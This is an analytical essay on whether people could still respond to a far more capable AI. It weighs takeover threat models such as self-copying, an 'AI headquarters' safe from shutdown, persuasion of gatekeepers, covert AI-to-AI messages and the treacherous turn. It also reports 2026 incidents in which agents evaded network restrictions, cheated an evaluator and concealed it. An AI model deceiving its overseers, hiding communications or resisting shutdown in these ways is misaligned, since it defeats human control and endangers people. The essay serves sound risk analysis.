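# Whether humans could still respond effectively to a far more capable AI

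## What the claim says

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that if an AI far more capable than people began to act against them, nothing people devised after that point would work, and only measures they had set up earlier could help. The claim is part of the debate over whether advanced AI might escape human control, but most of it concerns strategy in general. Much the same question arises when a chess player faces a stronger opponent or a small country faces a large army.

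Suppose an AI system that plans and engineers far better than any person has copied itself onto computers in a dozen countries. It no longer obeys its developer, and it is renting more hardware. A government learns of this, and its ministers meet that evening to decide what to do. One proposes cutting the power to the largest datacentres. Another wants to take the national network offline, or to ask a different company's AI for help. The claim is that any response they devise at the meeting will fail, because the system has foreseen it or can counter it faster than they can carry it out. On this view, only measures that were ready before the government learned of the system could save them.

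That is still too loose to test, because it could mean any of these:

- Late responses never work.
- Late responses rarely work.
- Late responses work only where they draw on something prepared beforehand.

A single good counterexample refutes the "never" version. Testing the "rarely" version requires a count of cases, but first someone has to decide which past contests resemble a contest with an AI, and that is most of the difficulty. The "only with preparation" version is compatible with any number of late successes, so testing it requires examining what each success depended on. Every response depends on something that already existed, if only telephones and roads, so this version needs a fairly strict definition of preparation to avoid being trivial.

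No version of the claim guarantees that preparation works. An AI that can outplan a government's cabinet can perhaps also find the rehearsed measure and disable it in advance, leaving people to improvise. Improvising arguably even has a small advantage, because nobody can study a plan that does not exist yet. Whether an improvised response can work is a separate question from whether a prepared one would survive.

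### The capability gap

A capability gap is a lasting difference between two sides in how well they plan, invent, persuade and act, such as the difference between a chess grandmaster and a beginner. A difference in numbers doesn't count, so two equally good generals have no capability gap even if one has ten times as many soldiers. A burglar who knows tonight's guard rota falls just outside the definition, because his advantage will be gone tomorrow. Chess players can separate skill from material by playing at piece odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

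With AI, a lead in skill is harder to separate from a lead in numbers, because a skilled system can be copied. *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a report by the Russian news site MK.ru, summarises a 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They argued that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, a single developer could command the equivalent of millions of leading researchers.

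The gap in capability between humans and an AI has a size, a breadth and a rate of growth. Size matters because the ministers would have better prospects against a system that plans about as well as the best human strategist than against one as far ahead of that strategist as he is of a child. Breadth matters just as much. A modern chess program beats every human, but nobody fears it because it can do nothing else and anyone can switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on general-purpose AI, lists skills relevant to escaping control, including acting autonomously, deceiving, persuading, inferring what people believe, evading oversight and making copies of itself. Experts do not agree on which combination of skills, or what level of each, an AI would need to escape. An AI that was excellent at engineering but poor at persuasion might still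 be stuck if it needed a human to open a door.

How much humans lose by deliberating for an evening depends on how fast the AI is improving. Early writers often imagined AI as a hand-written program that could improve itself from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that today's systems would take months or years to improve that much because they need long training runs. With fast growth, the first system to take off leaves every rival behind, while with slow growth several projects advance together and none has a massive lead, so humans may be able to call on other AI systems of nearly equal ability. The researchers whose paper MK.ru summarised worry about an intermediate case, in which years of progress happen in months or less, though they call its consequences uncertain and allow that supply chains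 may delay physical technologies.

The phrase "a far more capable AI" leaves out how broad the capability gap is and how fast it is growing. The claim might well be true if the gap is large, broad and growing fast, and false if it is equally large but narrow, or broad but nearly static.

### Before and after the conflict opens

Open conflict begins when the weaker side learns that the stronger side is acting against it. The Monday meeting is part of open conflict, but the weeks before it are not, when the system was already copying itself and technicians saw only some odd network traffic. A milder real case had a similar hidden stage. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems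 of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. Under this definition, the case was not an open conflict for as long as nobody at either company knew what the agents were doing.

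A late countermove is a response that people devise or first organise after the stronger side has begun to act openly, such as ministers improvising a power cut to a datacentre. Lateness depends on the order of events, not on haste. A parliament that rushes through emergency powers after a false alarm, a month before the stronger side acts openly, has not acted late.

A prepared option is a measure whose tools, authority and people were in place before the conflict began. A power cut is a prepared option if the operators rehearsed it beforehand, know which switches to throw and have standing legal orders to throw them. An excellent plan that no minister has the power to order does not quite qualify. If ministers obtain that power after the conflict begins and then carry out the plan, they are making a late countermove that draws on preparation. The "only with preparation" version of the claim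 allows such a countermove to succeed.

Real events do not always fit clearly into either prepared options or late responses. On 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The kill switch was a prepared option. The manual stop was a second one if the engineers followed a rehearsed procedure. If they improvised, it was a late response that succeeded, though against a system far less capable than the one in the ministers' case.

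The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer change the outcome much, whether or not they have noticed. In the ministers' case, it might be the hour at which the system secures its first copy on hardware that no government can locate, which may not be the hour at which the ministers hear about it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has sketched scenarios in which the point of no return comes well before any visible takeover. If it does, every late countermove fails, for a reason that has little to do with how clever the ministers are. A milder form of this worry appears in ordinary policy. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). That warning concerns slow legislation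 in peacetime and does not imply that an emergency response would fail.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve "complete world domination". A state that could destroy all its rivals' nuclear forces in a single strike, without retaliation, would plausibly have such an advantage.

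One borderline case pimpale gives is the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise, President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll, and the Soviet Union caught up. Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it, so on his definition the question is whether the United States could have dominated the world had it tried. Under pimpale's narrower definition, the holder must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The United States lacked the will, so its monopoly doesn't meet that definition.

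If we stipulate that the AI in the story of the ministers' meeting has a decisive strategic advantage, we also stipulate that the ministers lose, and we learn nothing from their defeat. The claim needs an argument that a capability gap of a given size, breadth and rate gives its holder such an advantage. Mateusz doubts this for states, noting that the United States fought in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq with an enormous lead in wealth and weapons and did not get its way. But he is arguing against the idea that America could use AI to impose its values on China without unacceptable moral harm, and an attacker that does not care about such harm has an easier task. He says explicitly that an AI might be able to take over or wreck civilisation even if no state could use one to reorder the world.

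### Losing, and losing less

An effective response could mean winning or limiting the damage. Winning would mean bringing the AI back under control or destroying it. Limiting the damage is a lower bar, which a response could meet if fewer people died, some regions kept running their own affairs, or the fight was difficult enough that the AI left something alone. A response could limit the damage considerably without coming close to winning.

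Nuclear deterrence meets this lower standard. A country that can strike back after a devastating attack has not won anything, but the prospect of retaliation may prevent the attack. As pimpale lays out, an attacker can escape deterrence only by breaking one of the conditions that make retaliation credible. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order it, the weapons must survive, and the punishment must hurt the attacker in a way that matters to it. The last condition seems doubtful in the ministers' case, because a system with copies in a dozen countries may have little that a missile could usefully threaten.

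People who make this claim usually mean that a late response would neither defeat the AI nor limit the harm it does. Showing both takes more argument than showing only the first, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. For example, a government that cannot remove the system from foreign datacentres might still keep its own hospitals and water supply running by hand.

### Who advances the claim and who doubts it

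The best-known early version of the claim is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that the first system to get far enough ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage and shape the future as it chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much stronger version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes people at essentially every mental task, and would not get a second try.

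*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI and believe they could never regain it. This is the strongest version of the claim, that humans could never respond effectively, applied to a very large gap in capability. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the operators to keep control, and believe that the first state or company to build such a system could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. Both camps expect the weaker side to be helpless, but they disagree about who the stronger side would be. Adherents of the replacement doctrine think AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and military order, so they don't expect humans to face this situation.

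The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites sceptics who mostly argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Someone could accept these arguments and still think that humans would lose to a far more capable AI if they ever had to confront one. Fewer objections address the claim directly. Critics whom pimpale summarises say that intelligence may not turn into military power quickly, because new weapons need energy, materials and slow physical experiments, and that even a strong weapon may not prevent retaliation.

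### How official assessments rate loss of control

Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside human control in ways that developers and users did not intend. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such a loss of control. A chatbot that threatens a user but still runs where its developer deployed it has misbehaved but has not gone rogue.

Official and semi-official definitions of loss of control vary, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes that the literature offers no common, clear one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which leaves open whether they could regain that ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global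 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) limits the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits it to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under definitions like these two, a late response that easily restored control could not count as a recovery from loss of control, because its success would show that control had not been lost.

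The Safety Report, published in February 2026, gives no probability for such scenarios. It says expert opinion on their likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find them implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the worst outcomes include human extinction. The report found that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. For instance, agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The report also says that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation". This lends some support to the "only with preparation" version of the claim but is much weaker, since preparation can be necessary for a good response even if not every improvised response is hopeless.

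Part of that account is now out of date. The Safety Report names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in its 21 September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together that summer in a real system. Two months earlier, the panel's preliminary report had found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to the news outlet Rudaw.

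The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Humans did stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the panel warns that this does not show people could stop more capable ones. In its press release, the panel also leaves open whether current safeguards would hold against agents that can work out how those safeguards operate and get around them. This doubt concerns options prepared in advance, and it would stand even if the "never" version of the claim were false.

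## The argument, premise by premise

People who defend the claim seldom set it out in numbered steps, but most of their reasoning fits four premises and a conclusion:

1. A much more capable agent foresees most of the moves people could make, and finds moves they do not foresee.
2. It can choose when the conflict opens.
3. It can turn its ability into physical power before people respond.
4. A human response needs detection, agreement and working tools. Each of these takes time, and the agent can attack each of them.

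Therefore, measures that people first devise after the conflict opens will mostly fail.

This conclusion is the "rarely" version of the claim.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together describe a race. Let P be the time an AI needs, counting from its first hostile step, to gain so much physical power that people can no longer undo what it has done. Let h be its head start, meaning the time that passes before people know what it is doing. Let r be the time they then need to agree on a response and carry it out. A late countermove arrives in time only if

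h + r < P

Suppose the AI needs two years to build its own factories. If people notice after three months and take six months to act, they have more than a year to spare. If the AI needs only six weeks, they would be too late even if they noticed on the first day. In effect, the premises are that h can be large, P is small and r is large. Foresight helps the AI with all three, and it still helps after people have acted, because an AI that foresaw their response may have a counter ready.

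An AI could lengthen its head start by behaving well until it was ready. As for r, the research organisation Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rapid AI progress would confront people with challenges "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". Forethought was referring to slow work such as agreements to share power, and thought some of it feasible only if people started early. An emergency order is quicker than a treaty, but it passes through many of the same offices.

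### Moves that people do not foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their chapter on this subject "We'd Lose". Their online companion to it, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the questions the chapter takes up, including how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop decisive technology. They think people can be sure of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program, so their case does not depend on naming the winning moves.

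The surprises they expect are mostly technological. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the companion, points out that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess the inventions of the next hundred years. A war ministry in 1850 could have prepared for better cannon, but hardly for radar or nerve gas.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare human engineers with natural selection. Evolution builds complicated things through small changes, each of which must be useful on its own. If an improvement needs five genes at once, and each gene is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, which is too rare for the combination to spread. An engineer who sees that five changes work together can make all five at once. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a much better designer than people could reach designs that people cannot. The inference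 is reasonable, but it stretches the comparison. Evolution does not think, so the difference between a good engineer and a far better one might be smaller than the difference between evolution and an engineer.

Even critics of the book disagree about how much of this to accept. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* complains that the book leaves important assumptions undefended, but grants that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to flourish could probably kill everyone. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

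### Gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people's position with that of gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans decide. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. He uses the comparison to argue for designing AI differently, and it supports premise 1 only indirectly.

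The gorilla comparison shows what a large gap in capability looks like to the weaker side. A gorilla can charge a poacher, but it cannot plan a response to a logging concession because it has no idea that such a thing exists. Most of the damage to gorillas came from hunting, disease and the clearing of forests, without people having to plan a war against them. The remaining gorillas survive largely because some people protect them.

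In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a reason to doubt that an AI would ever surpass humans as humans surpassed gorillas. Some very simple computing machines can run only certain kinds of program, but past a modest threshold, a machine can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold among animals. Since the invention of language, they argue, humanity's achievements have depended less on individual brainpower than on how much people could learn from one another. On this account, humans gained their advantage over gorillas by crossing that threshold, and an AI would need to cross a second one to gain a similar advantage over people, which Barak and Edelman doubt would happen.

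This is a good objection to the idea that an AI's plans must be forever beyond human understanding, but it is less reassuring in an emergency because it only holds "given enough time". A weapon that people could understand after ten years of study would still surprise them if it arrived tomorrow.

### The limits of prediction

The other half of premise 1 is that the AI foresees what people will do. Barak and Edelman think the world is too chaotic for anyone to see very far ahead, and that extra intelligence therefore helps less as plans get longer. Their main example is weather forecasting, where sophisticated models beat simple ones over a few days but lose their advantage over longer periods.

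Suppose that small errors in forecasts of a chaotic system double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend a forecast by only about twenty days, because about ten doublings would make the errors a thousand times larger. Gaining another twenty days would require improving the measurements by another factor of a thousand. If politics is anything like this, an AI with vastly better information than a cabinet would see only somewhat further ahead.

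Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average for Swedish men, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to long-range strategy, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AI, because boards and voters choose leaders for many reasons besides strategic skill, and scores within the human range are a poor guide to a mind far outside it.

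A more serious difficulty is that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. Someone balancing a broom on his palm can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but he keeps it upright by constantly correcting it. Similarly, an AI that watches events closely and reacts within seconds might not need to predict in detail what ministers will do next week. It could also avoid long chains of moves and choose plans that succeed under most circumstances. A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay added that an AI has to find only one strategy with a large advantage, while defending the essay's claim requires ruling out every such strategy.

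Chaos is a good reason to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but it gives little reason to doubt that one could react faster than people.

Persuasion is a special case because the AI would be trying to steer people as well as predict them. The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002. Someone playing an AI locked in a box had two hours, over an online chat, to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out, with nothing of value to offer in return. The gatekeepers had heard that the "AI" was dangerous, and at least two of them released it anyway. A couple of volunteers in a game are weak evidence, though the player who persuaded them was only human. Barak and Edelman are sceptical that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and mention how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But an official, unlike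 a dog, can follow an argument, and may also have debts that an AI could exploit.

### Pests that people cannot get rid of

People are far more intelligent than rats, mosquitoes and bacteria but have mostly failed to get rid of them. The World Health Organization has declared only one human disease eradicated, smallpox, in 1980. The organisation began a worldwide campaign against malaria in 1955, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes in many places evolved resistance, and in 1969 the organisation gave up on eradicating malaria everywhere in the near future.

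Mosquitoes' resistance to DDT was, loosely speaking, a late response, though no mosquito devised it. A few among vast numbers of insects happened to carry a protective mutation, and they survived and bred. A side that cannot plan at all can apparently defeat a move by a side that plans very well, as long as it tries enough variations and can survive losing nearly everyone who tries the wrong one.

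Humans are badly placed to do the same. Their generations take about 25 years, they are large and easy to find, and they need farms and clean water. They are more like the big, slow-breeding animals that have fared worst against people than like mosquitoes. Pests also benefit from human restraint, since nobody would burn down a city to kill its rats, but a hostile AI might not show the same restraint. And people have sometimes defeated a pest completely once they understood its weak point. In the twentieth century, American entomologists cleared the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh, from the United States by releasing huge numbers of sterilised males, a method the flies had no defence against.

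People could still imitate the variety among mosquitoes. If a thousand towns each improvised a response, an AI would have to foresee more than if they all followed one national plan, and one of them might find something that works. Even then, people would probably succeed only as pests do, by surviving in some places without defeating anyone.

### Turning ability into physical power

Foresight alone would not let an AI stop people from cutting a cable. Premise 3 is that the AI can acquire factories, weapons or some substitute for them before people respond. The most ambitious route Yudkowsky and Soares suggest is biological. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that copy themselves, and some double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could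 learn to give ribosomes new instructions, or build improved versions of them. A gram of something that doubled every day would weigh about a million tonnes after forty days. It would run short of light, nutrients or space at some point, but a weapon might not need to reach that weight.

They argue that a superintelligence running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, it would do about 27 years' worth of human thinking in a day. They accept that it would have to run physical tests, but expect these to slow it down only slightly.

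The argument depends heavily on that expectation. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a cube of material one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly present the lecture as a success for reasoning from physics, but they also report that a modern memory card holds only 1/57 of that information in a larger space. More than sixty years of work have not closed the gap. If 99 per cent of those sixty years went on thinking and 1 per cent on building and testing, a mind 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about two days, but the building and testing would still take seven months. The AI could shorten that by choosing better experiments or running many at once, though nobody knows by how much. But once thinking takes almost no time, P depends almost entirely on the physical work that remains.

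Making conventional weapons takes a lot of physical work. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a view, based on the history of earlier technologies, that military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a military has. Because robotics has advanced comparatively slowly, they think one may doubt that AI could speed up manufacturing enough for domination, at least in the short term.

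An engineered disease would need far less industry, but people could build defences against it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, estimated in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell infected people to quarantine by a factor of 3, and simple ways of boosting the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5. If these effects are independent, together they would cut spread by a factor of 18. Someone who would otherwise have infected 12 others would then infect fewer than one on average, so the outbreak would die out. These are rough guesses, and whoever designs a disease might design it to evade these defences. The defences are also prepared options, because they help only if the air filters and tests are in place before the outbreak.

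### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that an AI takeover would not require superintelligence. Human-level systems could do it if there were enough of them. His first premise is that training an AI, which means creating it, costs much more than running it afterwards, so a company that can afford to train a system can afford to run a great many copies.

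He measures both in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing that went into training would then run one copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparison this is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

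Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needed for transformative AI by comparison with biology. He assumes that a system able to do anything a remote worker could do arrives fairly early, around 2036. His figure for the computing needed to run the system is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. His figure for training it is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing that will be available by 2036. He says that using the central assumptions throughout would produce even more copies, at a later date.

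The number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs. If each needed a hundred times as much to do human-level work, perhaps because it had to reason at length before acting, the total would fall from 300 million to three million, still more than the US armed forces. The number that could run at once also depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run all 300 million copies as soon as it ended. If it took three months, they could run about 1.2 billion, because they would have to be four times as fast to finish training in that time.

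These systems are no more capable than the best people, but there are many of them, and Karnofsky stipulates that they all want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. His version therefore largely replaces premise 1 with a strong assumption about coordination.

It also needs premise 3. Karnofsky concedes that if it became obvious that the AIs were hostile, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers were. The AIs would therefore need property safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies to rent servers in the allies' names, or fool a company into believing that its machines were doing the company's work. A headquarters might also become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Each of these seems possible, but Karnofsky gives no timetable, and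 without one his argument does not settle whether P is small.

### Electricity, repairs and chips

In the meantime, everything the AI does depends on machines that people keep running. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first.

Some of these needs are more urgent than others. A datacentre that loses electricity stops at once, or when its backup generators run out of fuel. Without technicians to replace failed parts and repair the cooling, it would probably decline over weeks or months. An AI could run for years on the chips it already had, but it could not grow much without new ones. Chips are the hardest of the three to supply without people, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and rely on long chains of specialised suppliers.

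Almost any AI that depended on power engineers and datacentre technicians would stop if all of them went on strike, but it would need only enough of them to run enough sites. It could pay, deceive or threaten these workers, and most would have no way of knowing whom they were working for. Governments could cut the power, but this would also affect hospitals and water pumps on the same grid.

How long the AI needs human workers depends mainly on how soon robots can replace them. Introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez describes enormous pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligence, because whoever built it first would gain huge economic and military advantages. If that is right, people would end the AI's dependence on them before any conflict began, and a strike would no longer work.

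The conflict could instead start early, before robots can run power stations and make chips. The AI would then have to keep many people alive and working, perhaps for years, and those people would have some bargaining power. Robots may be able to replace a cooling pump fairly soon, but running the entire chip industry without people looks much further off. Nobody has a reliable estimate of when either will happen, and a patient AI would avoid open conflict until robots could do both.

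### People with AI tools of their own

So far the argument has compared an AI with people who have only ordinary equipment. Barak and Edelman object that people would have AI too.

Barak and Edelman divide AI systems by their goals. A short-term system produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a computer program or a design for a bridge. A long-term system pursues a strategy over years, and nobody can judge its decisions with confidence until the results are known. Only a long-term system could set out to take over the world, and it would have to defeat people who were using short-term systems. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. Both have superb engineers, so the all-AI company's only advantage is its chief executive, which may not be much better than a human in a chaotic world.

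Their objection fails if, in several important fields, only systems with long-term goals turn out to be powerful. They give several reasons to doubt this. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so people can use work they could not have produced. Researchers may be able to extract useful parts from a long-term system and run them separately. It is also hard to train a system on long tasks by rewarding it only at the end. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a system attempting a thousand-step task will reach the reward about once in 23,000 tries.

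Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading example of AI, and their point about training has held up least well. AI companies now train agents to carry out tasks with many steps, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. This is still short of carrying out a strategy that lasts years, so the objection holds, but it is weaker. Chess, which they mention in a footnote, is also an awkward precedent for their argument. People working with chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but the human partner now presumably adds nothing.

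Yudkowsky and Soares reject a different way of keeping up, enhancing people themselves. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they answer "No" and compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T Ford. They may well be right about enhancing brains, but their argument doesn't apply to Barak and Edelman's proposal, which is closer to giving people better tools.

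### Rival systems one step behind

Sam Altman offered an early version of the idea that AI could protect people from AI when OpenAI was founded. In an interview quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he said it was far more likely that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor than that a single AI would be a billion times more powerful than anything else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more careful version of this argument. They number successive levels of AI capability and consider the idea that some level N gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage over everyone with weaker AI. That might be true against people with today's systems but false against people with level N−1 systems. Perhaps an AI at level 30 would dominate opponents at level 15 but not opponents at level 29. Someone who argues that a future AI could easily defeat present-day humanity has therefore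 not yet shown that it could defeat the people who will be around when it arrives.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons to expect rivals to stay close. Returns to extra computing and data may be diminishing, which would make it harder to extend a lead than to catch up. A rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's model. They report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security against theft, and that only level 5 would stop a determined effort by a powerful state. A rival that was falling behind could also sabotage the leader's datacentres. But AI that improved its own algorithms might pull away quickly, and they regard the question as open.

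Whether humans could respond effectively depends heavily on how long the intermediate stage lasts. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argued that several years of roughly human-level AI would greatly complicate the case for a takeover, because wildly superhuman systems would then arrive in a different world. Defenders could use the AI of those years to find and repair weaknesses in important software. But Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would exist in those same years, so people would have reason to worry even before superintelligence exists.

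### Whether the tools would stay loyal

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about states that each control their own AI. At the ministers' meeting, one minister proposed asking another company's AI for help, but he could not be sure it would give any.

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among many AIs would not protect people if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans, and the AIs people had turned to for help would add to the strength against them. There is slight evidence that AIs could communicate without anyone noticing. The Argument mentions research in which one AI told another its favourite animal through a sequence of numbers that looked innocent. That message is much simpler than a plan of attack, but a person reading the numbers would have missed it.

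Rivals might keep up by stealing the leading model or distilling it, but both make this worse. A stolen copy is as capable as the original, and if the original is the rogue AI, the copy probably has the same goals. Distillation may also pass on some of those goals. The systems closest in ability to the rogue AI could therefore be the least trustworthy ones to use against it.

On the other hand, AIs will not necessarily side with each other. Two systems with different goals may compete for the same computers, and one might have good reason to expect no benefit from the other's victory. A narrow tool, such as a program that predicts protein shapes, would not take a side, although an attacker could tamper with it.

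Checking also lets people use work from an AI they don't trust. If an AI repairs a piece of software and supplies a mathematical proof that the result meets its specification, people can run the proof through a simple checker. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will make such proofs much more common. But the ministers could not check before morning whether strategic advice such as "cut the power in these four cities" was good or was sabotage. AI tools are thus most useful for work that people can verify, and much of that work, such as securing the power grid's software, takes so long that people would have to start before any conflict.

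### Where the weight falls

The argument depends less on premise 1 than on premise 3, although premise 1 comes first and receives much of the attention. Karnofsky's version hardly relies on premise 1, and an AI with perfect foresight but no physical power would still lose to someone who switched it off. Chaos weakens the strong form of premise 1, in which the AI foresees almost everything, more than any other part of the argument. A weaker form, in which the AI reacts faster than people and sometimes surprises them badly, is easier to defend and would be enough for the argument.

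The conclusion depends most on how long the AI takes to turn ability into physical power (P) and how long people take to find out (h). If h is at least as large as P, the point of no return comes before the conflict begins. If P is several years because the AI has to wait for robots, and people find out in the first few months, they have time to try several responses, even if some fail. The estimates of P implicit in this debate range from weeks to decades, and the evidence does little to narrow that range.

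The contrast between late measures and prepared ones depends on premise 4. Rehearsed plans and standing orders shorten r, and some preparations, such as air filters, also lengthen P. If r were already small, rehearsing would help little.

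## Who chooses when the conflict opens

According to premise 2, the AI can choose when open conflict begins. If so, it is unlikely to choose a moment when people are ready. It can wait and grow stronger until few human responses have much chance of working.

### The treacherous turn

In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines decades of progress in self-driving vehicles and military robots. Accidents happen, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic, but smarter systems cause fewer of them. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and the statistics support this. A research group then tests a general-purpose AI in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, and once it is strong enough, it turns on them without warning.

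An AI whose goals conflict with people's has good reason to cooperate while they can still switch it off, and loses that reason once they can't. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn. The AI's good behaviour before then is very weak evidence that it is friendly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is hostile. A friendly system would pass the test 99 per cent of the time, and a hostile one pretending to be friendly would pass 98 per cent of the time. After a pass, the tester should still think there is a 9.9 per cent chance that the system is hostile.

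A treacherous turn can happen without years of deceit beforehand. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has no hostile plan, so even someone who could read its plans would find nothing wrong.

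The legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning to sceptical theism, a reply to the argument that a good God would not allow so much suffering. Sceptical theists say God may have reasons people cannot grasp, so suffering is no evidence against him. The comparison raises a real problem, because if good behaviour is never evidence of good goals, no AI could earn trust by behaving well. But behaviour is uninformative only if the AI knows people are watching and can plan around them, so researchers can still learn something from tests the AI does not recognise as tests, or from examining its internal workings.

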